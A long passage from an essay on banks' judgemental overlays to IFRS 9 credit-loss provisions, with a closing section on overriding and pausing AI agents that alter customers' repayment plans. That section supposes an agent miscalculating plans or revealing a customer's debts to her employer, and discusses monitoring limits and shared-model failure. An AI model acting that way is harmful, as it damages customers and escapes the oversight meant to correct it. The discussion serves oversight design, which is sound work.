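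The disclosure standard, IFRS 7, already requires a bank to explain the inputs, assumptions and techniques behind its expected credit losses, and the reasons for any changes. The IASB staff paper *Feedback analysis—Credit risk disclosures* (2024) argues that this plainly includes overlays. Yet when the staff read the accounts of 30 banks, they found that some gave no information about overlays, and others gave only a general reason such as rising inflation. A few reported amounts by type of loan and by stage. Many respondents, including investors, wanted to know the amount, the reason and the bank's plan for removing the overlay.

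The staff opposed a rule for overlays alone, because managers also use judgement inside models. The objection is sound, since under such a rule a bank could avoid disclosing a £6.5m overlay by raising the PD until the model produced the same provision. The staff suggested exploring requirements for management's judgements in general, but IFRS 7 is already general, and banks have met it with vague explanations. A better rule would require banks to disclose the amount of every large adjustment, wherever in the calculation they made it.

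Experience in the UK suggests that more specific guidance can help. Three regulators there set up a taskforce that recommended what banks should disclose about their expected credit losses, and respondents to the review credited it with making disclosures better and more consistent. Some banks, however, thought the existing rules were sufficient and that new ones would cost more than they were worth.

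In May 2024, 13 of the 14 IASB members supported a project to improve IFRS 7, according to the project page for the board's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment*. In March 2026 the IASB's *Work Plan―Update* (2026) listed the project as inactive and reported that the board had no capacity for new work. At the end of May the staff were still considering when to start, and in August the project was still on the IASB's list of those waiting to begin. Banks preparing their 2026 accounts therefore have no specific international rule on disclosing overlays.

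### Records for reconstructing an override

Even good published accounts can't contain enough detail to reconstruct a single decision, so the bank has to keep the rest on file. Suppose a credit officer overrode a rating model in April 2020 to downgrade a hotel, and someone from outside the bank examines the decision two years later. That person would need:

1. The version of the model and the exact inputs it used, so that rerunning it gives the same rating.
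2. The model's rating and the officer's rating, with the date and time of each. If the bank's system overwrites the first with the second, nobody can compare them later.
3. The fact that the officer relied on, the evidence for it, and the date on which the officer learned it. A closure order dated 20 March can't justify a decision made on 18 March.
4. The calculation that led from that fact to the new rating, as a working file with its formulas. For an overlay, this includes a list of the loans it covers.
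5. Any other adjustment for the same risk, including changes to the model's inputs, so that a reviewer can look for double counting.
6. The names of the people who proposed, reviewed and approved the change, any target or bonus that depended on it, and any objections, including those that the approver rejected.
7. Similar cases that the officer left alone. If the bank downgraded one hotel and not the one next door, the reviewer needs both files to judge whether the officer was consistent.
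8. The date or event that should have prompted the bank to reconsider the rating, and what happened to the hotel.

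## Comparing overlays with the losses that followed

A bank that has kept both the model's figure and the final provision can compare each with the actual loss. In June 2021 the model gave an expected loss of £6m, and the analysts raised it to £12.5m. Suppose the bank lost £9m on these loans over the following year. The model's figure was then £3m too low and the final provision £3.5m too high, so the overlay made the error slightly larger.

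The overlay improves the provision if the loss is above £9.25m, halfway between the provisions with and without it. If the average loan is £0.5m and the LGD is 50%, each default costs £0.25m, and with two more defaults the overlay would have improved the provision.

### Scoring a provision

Over many overlays, the verdict can also depend on how the bank scores the misses. The analysts expected a loss of £10m with a probability of 75% and £20m with a probability of 25%. IFRS 9 requires the average of the two, £12.5m. A colleague might ignore the worse case and provide £10m. If the analysts' probabilities are right, the three figures would score as follows over many such forecasts:

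| Provision | Average miss | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| £6m (model) | £6.5m | 61 |
| £10m (worse case ignored) | £2.5m | 25 |
| £12.5m (with overlay) | £3.75m | 18.75 |

The colleague who ignored the worse case scores best on the average miss. A bank that scores its analysts this way encourages them to leave out unlikely disasters. Squaring each miss before averaging gives large misses more weight, and the true expected loss then gets the best average score. If the loss is £9m, the model still scores better (a squared miss of 9 against 12.25), but that is one result rather than an average.

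More results are hard to get. A bank may have fifty overlays from 2020, but if a vaccine arrives early, nearly all of them will be too high at once, so they amount to far fewer than fifty separate tests.

### Whether caution should count in an overlay's favour

A provision that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high, because the bank may pay out money it needs to cover losses. With a loss of £9m, the overlay is the better choice if a £1 shortfall is considered worse than an excess of about £1.17, which many depositors would accept.

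But this reasoning has no natural limit. If a pound of shortfall counts ten times as much as a pound of excess, even a provision of £30m scores better than the model's £6m, although it is more than three times the loss. IFRS 9 doesn't allow safety margins in provisions, so caution shouldn't improve an overlay's score for accuracy. Any margin belongs in the bank's capital, where outsiders can see it.

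### NatWest from 2020 to 2022

NatWest Group sorts its post-model adjustments by reason, which makes it possible to follow them over three years.

| End of year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic uncertainty | £878m | £584m | £352m |
| Releases held back despite the models' record | £49m | £219m | £0m |
| Other | £68m | £198m | £59m |
| Total adjustments | £995m | £1,001m | £411m |
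| Total provision | £6,186m | £3,806m | £3,434m |
| Adjustments as a share of the provision | 16% | 26% | 12% |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 leave out small adjustments on Irish loans that the bank was selling.

Most of the money set aside in 2020 was for defaults that had not yet happened. The charge for credit losses rose from £696m in 2019 to £3,242m, but the part for loans already in Stage 3 rose only from £590m to £616m. The expected surge in defaults did not happen. Stage 3 loans fell from £6.4bn at the end of 2020 to £5.0bn a year later and were £5.1bn at the end of 2022, though the Irish sales may explain some of the fall. Default rates rose moderately in 2022 but generally stayed at or slightly below their pre-pandemic level.

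Write-offs are a poor test over so short a period because a bank writes off a loan when it has given up on recovering the money, often long after the default. The £937m that NatWest wrote off in 2020, up from £792m in 2019, probably came largely from loans that were in trouble before COVID-19. In 2022 "write-offs and other" reduced the provision by only £537m, but some loans that defaulted after the lockdowns may still have been in recovery.

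The adjustments can be judged more precisely by looking at each reason separately. The second row of the table shows the £49m that managers kept in 2020 despite contrary evidence from the bank's own monitoring. By the end of 2022 the bank had dropped these adjustments, mainly because it had introduced new models. The feared rise in defaults had not come, so on the evidence to that date the monitoring was right and the managers were too cautious. Even so, the bank was postponing some recalibrations for the same reason, for the third year running.

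The managers have a better case on businesses that had borrowed under the state schemes. At the end of 2022, NatWest Group still held £108m for remaining COVID-19 risks, including the risk that the schemes would make it harder to recover its own loans. Customers with Bounce Back loans owed the bank £5.1bn in other debt at the end of 2021, with 2.8% of it in Stage 3. A year later they owed £4.5bn, with 3.9% in Stage 3. The rise is what one would expect if support had postponed some defaults, though a new definition of default may have contributed to it.

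In retail banking the total overlay hardly changed, from £159m in 2021 to £153m in 2022, but the reasons for it did. The 2021 figure included £95m for payment holidays and for releases that managers had held back. In 2022 the bank replaced this with £127m for customers at risk from inflation, a change that the totals alone don't show.

The table also leaves out much of the bank's judgement. In 2020 NatWest Group changed the models themselves by delaying predicted defaults by up to 12 months, lowering the default rates for many businesses, and capping its projections for companies at three times the default rates of the financial crisis. These changes probably reduced the provision, which turned out to be the right direction. The bank then raised it with £995m of adjustments, which in hindsight probably moved it the wrong way. Subtracting only the £995m would therefore not show what the models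 would have produced without human intervention.

### Lloyds and Barclays

In Lloyds Banking Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020*, managers forecast that arrears and defaults among business customers would rise in 2021 as state support ended. They expected the rise to start showing in the second quarter, when repayments began to fall due, and probably to continue for several years.

Lloyds set aside £4.2bn of provisions in 2020 and took £1.2bn back into profit in 2021, according to City AM's *Lloyds Bank’s profits in the lift as lender’s mortgage book surges*. The net cost was £3.0bn, or £1.5bn a year, compared with about £1.3bn in 2019 for the retail and commercial businesses together. The pandemic therefore raised the average annual charge only a little, but it moved a great deal of profit from 2020 to 2021.

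Those figures cover all of Lloyds' provisions. The bank's most visible overlay was £400m, which it added for the group as a whole at the end of 2020 because nobody knew how well the vaccines would work or how quickly people would get them. Lloyds kept the full amount through 2021 and released it in the first nine months of 2022. Similarly, NatWest kept its adjustments at £1.0bn in 2021 while cutting its total provision by 38%. At both banks, the modelled provisions fell first and people kept the overlays for longer.

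One Barclays overlay is much easier to judge. The bank's model left out the state guarantee when predicting losses on Bounce Back loans, so the bank subtracted £380m in 2021, according to Barclays' *Annual Report 2022*. The government had promised to cover these loans in full, so the bank could justify the correction from the terms of the scheme without predicting how many borrowers would default. It dropped the overlay in 2022 after improving the model.

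### Why a release does not prove a mistake

NatWest Group published the provision it would have held on performing loans at the end of 2020 under each of its four economic scenarios alone.

| Scenario | Weight | Provision | Forecast unemployment in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 20% | £2.76bn | 4.5% |
| Base case | 40% | about £3.31bn | 6.3% |
| Downside | 30% | £3.85bn | 7.7% |
| Extreme downside | 10% | £5.79bn | 12.0% |

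The bank provided the weighted average, about £3.6bn. If the upside scenario had happened exactly as written, £0.84bn of that would have been left over, even if every weight had been right.

Unemployment turned out lower than in the upside scenario; NatWest Group later put it at 3.8% for 2022. This is some evidence that the scenarios were too gloomy, but four scenarios can only represent a wider range of possibilities, and the state changed the outcome after the bank had made its estimate. In March 2021, after the bank had published its 2020 accounts, the British government extended its wage scheme from the end of April to the end of September.

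The scenarios were also a weak test of the overlays, because the bank left its judgemental adjustments for economic uncertainty unchanged when it calculated the four provisions. Some of that money covered the risk that support would fail, and a bank certain of a strong recovery would have needed less of it. The true surplus in the upside scenario could therefore have been larger than £0.84bn.

Even an honest bank should expect to release provisions more often than it runs short. In the June 2021 example, there is a 75% chance that the provision proves £2.5m too high and a 25% chance that it proves £7.5m too low. Five such overlays would all be too high about 24% of the time. A reviewer who counts releases would then suspect the bank of padding its provisions, although its errors average zero. Adding up the errors in pounds over many years, including at least one bad year, is a better test.

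### Releases that offset the models

A release can also come at a convenient time for a bank, when it offsets new provisions. In 2022, worse economic forecasts added £341m to NatWest's provision, while changes in its adjustments removed £428m. (The total adjustments fell by more than that, probably because of the Irish loans.) At Lloyds, the release of the £400m partly offset new provisions for inflation. Deloitte's *IFRS 9 4Q22 results update* reports that, more widely, modelled losses rose significantly in late 2022 and banks offset most of the rise by releasing overlays.

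There is a legitimate reason for this: if an overlay covers a risk that the model misses, keeping it after the model begins to pick up that risk would count the risk twice. The pandemic was also fading as inflation rose, so a bank could have had good reason to release an overlay for one risk while its model added losses for another. But a bank that wanted steady profits would have made the same entries. Researchers cannot tell these motives apart from the totals alone, so they look for links between provisions and what a bank stands to gain.

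### Overlays and profits at 51 banks

The ECB found such a link in its 2024 review. Overlays rose with profit before provisions, but model provisions did not. The ECB measured profits and provisions at 51 banks as a percentage of performing loans, and the slope for overlays was statistically significant at the 95% level.

Earlier ECB research had linked total provisions to profits, and the new figures suggested that banks were using overlays to smooth profits from year to year. The ECB added that this was not an argument against overlays in general.

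The comparison covers only one date, and finding that one slope is statistically significant and the other is not does not establish that the two differ. Besides riskier lending, rising interest rates could be an innocent explanation for the 2023 result. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the ECB raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4%. A bank with many variable-rate loans earned more interest, while its borrowers faced higher payments. Models built on years of low rates could underestimate the resulting risk of default. The bank would then have had higher profits and a sound reason for a larger overlay, with no change in its model's provisions.

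Following the same banks for several years would help separate these explanations. If a bank's overlays rise in its good years and fall in its bad ones, regardless of how its borrowers are doing, smoothing is the more likely cause. The overlays contained information about future defaults if defaults later turn out higher where overlays were larger.

### Different ratings for the same German borrower

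*Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues, 2022) has a stronger research design, though it studies credit ratings, not overlays, and a period before the pandemic. German banks with listed shares or bonds had to adopt IFRS 9 and began preparing in 2016, while other German banks kept the national accounting rules. The central bank's credit register contains the internal ratings that both groups gave their borrowers. The researchers could therefore compare ratings of the same company by banks with different incentives, so differences in the companies' true risk could not explain the results.

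During the preparation period, the banks adopting IFRS 9 became 7.27 percentage points less likely than the others to assign a given borrower a rating that would put its loan in Stage 2. The shift equaled half of the adopting banks' earlier share of Stage 2 loans, and it reduced the intended effect of the new rules on provisions by about 24%.

The ratings differed most at the investment-grade line, which marks off safer borrowers, and less the further a borrower was from it, mainly because the adopting banks avoided downgrades. A loan stays in Stage 1 as long as its rating is investment grade. If the rating drops below that line, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the provision rises about eightfold on average. The location of the gap is the most telling part of the result, because there is no obvious reason for an honest improvement in rating methods to change ratings most at that line. The gap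 was also wider for longer loans and larger exposures, where a downgrade costs more.

Bischof and colleagues compared banks' ratings with one another rather than with later defaults, so they cannot establish which group's ratings were more accurate. The adopting banks also reduced their real risk, which offset some of the harm. They became 11.2 percentage points more likely than the others to end their relationship with a borrower that was still in Stage 1 but at high risk of leaving it.

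The German and ECB findings point to bias in different places, but both can be true. The German banks appear to have shaded their ratings, which feed the models, so the models may be biased even though the ECB's result could suggest that self-interest enters only through overlays. If many banks give slightly generous ratings near the same threshold, their modelled provisions will be too low but won't vary with profit. A ban on overlays might then just move managers' discretion into the ratings, where it is harder to see.

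### Share prices and the following year's profit

In *The Value Relevance of Overlays*, a master's dissertation from Lisbon, Amaral (2023) studied how investors responded to overlays, using the 2020 and 2021 annual reports of 36 EU banks (72 observations). Amaral related each bank's overlays to its share price three months after year-end. Each extra euro of overlay per share was associated with a share price €1.05 lower, after controlling for book value and profit before overlays.

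An extra euro of profit before overlays was associated with a price €0.97 higher, though that estimate was less certain. On these figures, investors treated a euro of overlay much like a euro of lost profit. If they had thought overlays were savings that would soon return to them, the price should have fallen by less. This is some evidence against the idea that overlays were a hidden reserve, unless managers hid it well enough that investors didn't recognise it.

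However, the estimate is fragile because it may reflect little more than one bank. The median overlay was about €0.04 per share, while the largest, from one bank in one year, was €84.28. That single observation accounts for about 97% of the variation in overlays across the sample, measured by squared distance from the mean.

Amaral also tested whether overlays in 2020 predicted profits or operating cash flow in 2021, and found no significant link. This result is consistent with accurate overlays, which would not change the next year's profit. If a bank makes a £10m overlay in 2020 and loses exactly that amount in 2021, the provision absorbs the loss and profit in 2021 stays the same. An excessive overlay would raise the next year's profit when the bank released the excess. Amaral found no sign of such an increase, but a test with only 36 observations could easily have missed it. The dissertation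 does not compare overlays with credit losses, and leaves earnings management to future research.

### Safeguards against self-interest

The freedom that let banks correct their models in 2020 also let them choose convenient figures. A loan officer who can overrule a scorecard for a good reason can also do it to help a friend. Similarly, a committee that can add £400m because of uncertainty about a vaccine can add it just because profits are high that year. Without this freedom, a bank would have to use a 32% probability of default that everybody knows is wrong, so the practical problem is how to make the freedom harder to misuse.

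There is some evidence that capital helps. In the German data, the gap in ratings was smaller at well-capitalised banks, perhaps because a bank with capital to spare gains less from a low provision. There is also some evidence for holding people accountable for the results of their decisions. When the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied began to assess its loan officers on past defaults, personal ties and sales targets mostly did less damage. Amaral also reviews an earlier study of 31 countries, in which strong legal enforcement went with less earnings management. None of this evidence is about overlays, and many other factors could explain the differences between countries.

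Bischof and colleagues suggest that where supervisors can't verify a precise estimate, a coarse rule may work better, such as a general addition to every bank's provisions. A rule like that leaves managers little to manipulate. But it treats loans to hotels and software companies alike, and an automatic formula might have performed as badly in the spring of 2020 as the banks' own models did. A coarse rule would be better for building up reserves in good years than for making corrections during a crisis.

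Independent review, committee approval and separate records of the model's figure are sensible, but the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. The ECB already holds much of the data it would need to test them. It could compare the 30 banks whose governance and controls it rated satisfactory with the rest, checking whether their overlays follow profits less closely and whether their provisions at the end of 2023 came closer to the losses of the next two years.

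## Reducing and removing an overlay

In September 2021, when adjustments still added about a fifth to UK banks' modelled losses, Saporta called them "only a temporary solution". A bank can plan to remove an overlay on a fixed date, when some measure recovers, or when it has rebuilt the model. A bank that removes the overlay too soon relies on a model that still doesn't work, and one that waits too long holds money against losses that are no longer likely.

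### Three ways to end an overlay

The £6.5m overlay in the June 2021 example has two parts. Raising the PD from the model's 1.2% to the normal 2% accounts for £4m, and the other £2.5m covers the chance that state support had only postponed defaults.

Suppose the bank decides in June to remove the overlay on 31 December 2021, three months after the British wage scheme ends. A borrower who loses her job when the scheme closes misses her first instalment on 1 November and is not in default until the end of January. The overlay would end a month before the first defaults it was meant to cover. A fixed date is simple, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the crisis will last. The date works better as a deadline for the committee to review fresh evidence and either reapprove the overlay or let it lapse. Even then, a busy committee may renew it out of habit.

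Tying an overlay's release to a measure keeps it in line with the evidence, but payment holidays and wage support had distorted the obvious measures. If the bank had promised to release the overlay once arrears returned to their pre-pandemic level, it could have done so immediately, because arrears were already low. A safer measure would be missed payments among borrowers who had gone at least six months without either form of support. The bank should also reduce the overlay gradually. Under a rule that removes the whole overlay when the default rate falls below 2%, a fall from 2.01% to 1.99% would release £6.5m at once. If staff instead update their estimate of the chance of postponement each quarter, the overlay shrinks in small steps.

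Saporta expected some adjustments to unwind mechanically as credit data returned to normal, but whether they do depends on how the bank has set them up. Suppose arrears normalise and the model's PD rises by itself to 2%, giving an ECL of £10m. If the overlay is a fixed £6.5m, the provision rises to £16.5m, although nobody thinks borrowers have become riskier. If the bank has instead set a target PD of 2.5% and books the difference, the overlay shrinks to £2.5m and the provision stays at £12.5m. But a target can also hide a real increase in risk. If the model's PD rises to 3% because borrowers are in trouble, the overlay becomes −£2.5m and the provision still stays at £12.5m.

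Waiting until the model has been rebuilt ties the release most closely to the fault, but rebuilding takes years and the risk may pass in the meantime. NatWest kept some of its adjustments until new models arrived in 2022, although the defaults it feared had not come. A bank can also release too early by dropping the overlay on the day the new model goes live. It can guard against this by running the new model on the June 2021 data. If the result is £11m, the model has taken over most of the correction, but if it is £7m, most of the fault is still there. Bailey (2024), in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL and climate risk*, wanted banks' plans to allow for new models that fail their first validation. (Bailey had taken over Saporta's post at the Prudential Regulation Authority.)

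Managers have some choice over timing in each case. At a bank that earns £40m, releasing the £6.5m raises profit by 16%, and someone who wants to release it can usually find a measure that has recovered. The best protection is for the committee to write down the criterion for release when it approves the overlay, before anyone knows which year's profit will be low. A release should also need as much evidence as the original overlay did.

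### Temporary data problems and lasting model faults

In 2021 UK banks had made limited progress with frameworks to stop them releasing pandemic adjustments before dealing with the underlying problems. Saporta also saw little analysis of why the modelled provisions were implausibly low. Without that analysis, a bank can't tell a temporary problem in its data from a lasting fault in its model.

| Why the modelled loss is too low | What has to happen before release |
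|---|---|
| Payment holidays keep arrears low | Borrowers resume payments and their records return to normal |
| Support has postponed some defaults | Borrowers go long enough without support to show whether they can pay |
| The model treats hotels and software firms alike | A new model separates them, or hotels are no longer riskier than the model assumes |
| The model's data come mostly from good years | The bank tests a new model against bad years |

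Releasing the money and marking the model's fault as resolved should be separate decisions. Suppose hotels are full again in 2022 and repaying normally. The bank no longer has a reason to keep an overlay for them, but the model still can't distinguish a hotel from a software firm and will make the same mistake the next time travel stops. If the bank crosses the fault off its list when it releases the money, it will have to rediscover the fault in the next crisis.

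Banks had a reasonable excuse for not repairing their models by September 2021. Saporta accepted that repairs would take time and require more real data, and the data banks were collecting came from the pandemic.

### Retraining on data from 2020 and 2021

A model re-estimated on the pandemic data without adjustment may predict too few defaults when governments offer less help than they did in 2020 and 2021.

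Two unusual years can have a large effect on a model even when it is trained on a long history. Suppose a bank wants to predict how often borrowers default after their employer shuts down, because these borrowers matter most in a recession. It has records of 200 such borrowers from ordinary years, of whom 20% defaulted. It has another 800 from 2020 and 2021, of whom only 5% defaulted because the state was paying their wages. Four fifths of the data therefore come from the pandemic. The combined data contain 80 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, so the retrained model predicts a default rate of 8%. If employers close in the next recession and there is no wage scheme, 20% may default, and the model will have predicted fewer than half of those defaults.

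Governments may well provide less support in the next crisis. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a November meeting with euro-area finance ministers, warns that higher public debt limits governments' ability to cushion future shocks.

A model built without data from 2020 and 2021 may also predict too few defaults if the remaining data come mostly from the calm years before the pandemic, as Saporta pointed out. A bank that leaves out the pandemic years therefore needs data from an earlier recession.

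Some banks delayed recalibration to keep the distorted data out of their models, but this created a backlog of models built on data several years old. A model fitted on data from 2012 to 2017 and still in use in 2023 reflects how borrowers behaved when interest rates were very low. Bailey (2025), in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, gave the similar example of a model trained on a period of benign inflation, which becomes unreliable when inflation is high.

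One compromise is to use the pandemic years to rank borrowers and earlier recessions to set the overall default rate. Wilson and Kacer found some evidence for this: ordinary credit scores still helped separate the firms that defaulted on COVID loans from those that didn't. But the compromise works only if government support helped all borrowers about equally. Wage schemes went to people whose employers had closed, which made those borrowers look safer relative to everyone else.

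Lenders had also had to choose which past data to use after earlier crises, when forbearance (leniency towards borrowers in difficulty) had distorted the data. Yet in 2021 Saporta saw little evidence that banks had clear processes for making this choice, and wanted a strategy that they could apply consistently over time. A bank that decides afresh after each crisis can exclude the bad years as abnormal and keep the good ones.

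Two years later, the regulator's list of good practices included a clear framework for including or excluding data from periods of stress, with risk committees monitoring the combined effect on the models. Saporta (2023), in *Thematic feedback from the 2022/2023 round of written auditor reporting*, thought it was too early to judge how well banks were doing this because they had only begun to rebuild their models.

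A bank also can't back-test a rebuilt model at first, because losses take time to emerge. In 2025 Bailey expected gaps in the monitoring of models trained on recent data for this reason. A bank that replaces an overlay with such a model therefore still relies for a while on something it can't check, as it did with the judgement behind the overlay.

### How the overlays lasted from 2022 to 2026

At the end of 2023, overlays still made up about a quarter of provisions on performing loans at the banks in the ECB's review, though many people had expected them to shrink as new data came in. The ECB saw no downward trend and found this plausible, because the old default models could not capture so many new risks and the many ways they interacted. It also thought its own pressure on banks might have kept overlays high. In one year, the share of banks that provided for climate and environmental risks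 rose from 16% to 55%.

Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* shows a decline instead. The audit firm, formerly called Mazars, covers 26 banks in 11 countries in this yearly study.

| End of year | Overlays as an average share of all loan provisions |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 12% |
| 2024 | 10% |
| 2025 | 9% |

The ECB and Forvis Mazars figures for 2023 are closer than they look, because the ECB counted only provisions on performing loans, whereas Forvis Mazars included loans already in default. If performing loans account for about half of a bank's provisions and all of its overlays, overlays equal to 12% of total provisions are about a quarter of the provisions on performing loans. The trends are harder to reconcile. They may differ because the 26 banks include some in the UK, which had generally been cutting their overlays and were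 below the average. Overlays at individual banks in the study ranged from 0% to 48% of provisions in 2023.

Forvis Mazars attributed the 2023 fall in overlays to the lack of a major new shock and to banks gradually building old overlays into their models. When a bank builds an overlay into a model, its total provision should stay about the same. But in the 2026 edition, Forvis Mazars found that average provisions had fallen from 1.26% of loans in 2024 to 1.2% in 2025, compared with 1.57% in 2019. Banks therefore probably released some of the overlay money instead of moving it into their models, although they can also lower this average by selling or writing off bad loans.

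Smaller overlays still affected profits considerably. According to Forvis Mazars, changes in adjustments made up an average of 21% of the effect of expected credit losses on profit in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024 and 18% in 2023.

Letters from the UK regulator help explain why progress was slow. In October 2022 Saporta wrote that the performance of loss models "has continued to be impaired", according to MLex's *UK financial firms and auditors told to improve accounting models, climate risks* (2022). By September 2023, some banks had rebuilt models and removed the adjustments they had needed because of the old faults. Others were still using old models rated as underperforming, and a few showed little sign of a plan to replace them. Most banks had also decided that they needed new adjustments for inflation and higher interest rates. Some were crude, such as lowering the credit score of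 every company in a sector by one notch.

In September 2024 Bailey reported that rebuilding models had reduced some adjustments, but that banks' reliance on them was "likely to persist for the foreseeable future". Even relatively advanced banks still used old models with known limitations. Many borrowers were also about to move from cheap fixed-rate loans to more expensive ones, and the models generally did not capture the risk of borrowers defaulting some time after the switch.

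A year later, adjustments for this risk had generally fallen, for example on loans to households, many of which had already felt the effect on their incomes. This resembles releasing an overlay based on a measure, since a bank can see whether a household keeps up its new mortgage payments. That evidence may still be incomplete, because Bailey warned in 2024 that borrowers might not be able to sustain higher payments in the longer term, and in 2025 thought the full effect of higher rates might not yet have emerged. Banks had also made less progress with their models for companies than with those for households.

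*UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (Gerken and Wallis, 2026), the regulator's January 2026 letter to chief executives on its priorities for the year, told banks to prioritise fixing any shortcomings in how they manage model risk. The letter does not mention overlays. The ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028 include new risks in provisioning, according to *Novel Challenges from "Novel Risks"* (2026), a paper by d-fine, a consultancy that advises banks on these risks. By November 2026 the ECB considered the quality of euro-area banks' loans broadly stable, but corporate insolvencies were rising and the conflict in the Middle East was adding to the pressure on firms exposed to energy prices. A bank that had released an energy overlay from 2022 might have needed a new one by then.

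### Neglected models or risks without data

Overlays that last for years could mean that banks have neglected their models. An overlay makes a bad model tolerable, and in any one year it costs much less than a rebuild. The UK letters support this reading for at least some banks. If rebuilding a model removed the need for an adjustment at some banks, others with the same fault could probably have removed theirs too. Some of them had no clear plan to try.

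The ECB defends lasting overlays, arguing that banks will keep facing risks for which they have no data. *Evidence-based supervision* (Buch, 2025), a speech by the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, describes a "risk assessment paradox", in which tools built on past data may become less useful just when foresight is most needed. Rebuilding a model can't fix this, because the new model is fitted to data from the last crisis. A bank with a perfect pandemic model by 2022 would still have needed an overlay for the energy shock.

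But a lack of data justifies an overlay only while the data are missing. In 2022 banks had little recent experience of households facing a steep rise in mortgage payments. By 2025 they had seen many, and Bailey reported that more UK banks were making interest rates a key driver of their new retail models. A bank that still relies on a rough overlay for this risk in 2027 will find it harder to justify it by a lack of data. For a trade war or a sudden change in climate policy, the data may never arrive in time, and a bank may always need some form of judgement.

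The total amount of overlays therefore doesn't show whether banks have removed old ones. If overlays stay at a quarter of provisions, they could be old ones that nobody has removed or new ones that replaced them. NatWest's retail overlay was almost the same size in 2021 and 2022, although most of the reasons for it had changed. New reasons don't prove that an overlay is new, since a bank that wants to keep its reserves can find another reason to hold the same money. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know when each overlay began, what fault or risk it covers, and whether the bank recalculated the amount when the reason changed.

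## Overriding or pausing an AI system that acts on its own

An AI agent is software, usually built on a general-purpose language model, that takes actions as well as producing text or numbers. It might send letters, move money or change customers' records. If an agent goes wrong for an afternoon, the bank may be unable to undo the agent's actions, whereas it can correct an overlay kept a year too long with one accounting entry.

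Suppose a lender with 400,000 personal-loan customers uses an AI agent to change repayment plans. A customer who has lost her job explains this in a chat window, and the agent can lower her instalments, lengthen her loan or grant a payment holiday without human approval. It changes 500 plans on an ordinary day, but 1,500 a day after a jump in unemployment. The lender can use much of what banks did in 2020, but some of their methods don't work on an agent.

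### Speed and irreversible actions

Quarterly review is often enough for a provision, but an AI agent keeps acting between reviews. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, adapt the formula for expected credit loss to agents. They multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius" (how far the harm reaches) instead of the probability of default, loss given default, and exposure at default.

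Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update makes the agent miscalculate every plan, at an average cost of £200 per customer. If that happens, the number of customers affected depends on how soon somebody stops the agent.

| Time until somebody stops the agent | Customers affected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 150 | £300 |
| One working day | 1,500 | £3,000 |
| One quarter (63 working days) | 94,500 | £189,000 |

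Speed also makes it easier to intervene badly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460m. Staff had no procedure to guide them and, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made the problem worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

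Even an instant alarm may come too late to prevent irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring and reversal cannot substitute for prevention in such cases, but much of their conclusion follows from the assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. A lender can partly choose whether that assumption holds. For example, nobody can recall a customer's file once an agent has emailed it to an outside debt adviser, but the lender can hold the email until a member of staff has checked and released it.

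Nagaraj and Lee also argue that agents have no equivalent of the capital that absorbs a bank's losses. If an agent reveals a customer's debts to her employer, money held in reserve can compensate her but can't undo the disclosure.

### Outputs that nobody can correct with a number

The analysts in June 2021 could add £6.5m to the model's £6m because the output was a single number that they thought was too low. An agent's output is a conversation, a plan and several changes to records. If the agent offers some customers too much and misinforms others about their rights, analysts can't correct those errors by adjusting a number.

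Changing the agent's written instructions is the nearest equivalent of an in-model adjustment. This is quick, but its effects are hard to predict. Telling the agent to be more careful about long payment holidays may also make it refuse people who qualify for short ones. Restricting what the agent can do is more dependable. If the lender removes the agent's access to the direct debit system, the agent can't change a payment, whatever it writes to the customer.

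A lender can also have people override individual decisions. Kandikatla and Radeljić (*AI and Human Oversight*, 2025) distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in the decisions, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. They warn that review can delay urgent decisions. If each plan takes ten minutes to check, reviewing 1,500 plans a day would take about 36 people. With only ten, each reviewer would have less than three minutes per plan and would probably approve nearly everything.

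Those ten people may still take the blame for the agent's mistakes, a risk that Kandikatla and Radeljić also raise. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all. The lender would do better to have people decide on the few plans that could do serious harm and thoroughly check a random sample of the rest.

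### Many lenders with the same supplier

In 2020 each bank could correct its own loss model. A lender that rents a general-purpose model usually can't inspect or repair it, and its competitors may rent the same one. Aldridge and Krawciw describe how a supplier's update could change a trading strategy's results without triggering any of the firm's alerts, because no single component has broken.

Suppose ten lenders each face a 2% chance that their agent fails badly this year. If they use ten unrelated models, the chance that at least five fail is less than one in a million. If all ten depend on one model and its failure is the only danger, the chance that they all fail together is 2%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but if the shared model fails, every lender needs temporary staff in the same week. A fallback that uses the same model would fail too.

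Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring can't remove the shared risk. Their numbers are illustrative, so regulators can't use them to decide how strict a limit should be. One advantage of sharing a supplier is that a single repair can fix a fault for every customer.

### Staff who lose practice

Banks could turn to credit officers in 2020 because they still employed them. Once an AI agent has handled repayment plans for three years, the staff who used to arrange them may have left or lost some of their skill.

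There is some evidence from medicine that using AI can weaken the skills people need to work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

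Pausing an agent is harder to justify when the fallback has deteriorated, so a lender can become more dependent on its agent even if the agent hasn't improved. In the earlier example with B = 100 and H = 300, if the value of the staff's work falls from 60 to 30 a week, the chance of failure above which a pause is worthwhile rises from 10% to 17.5%.

### Systems that may recognise a test

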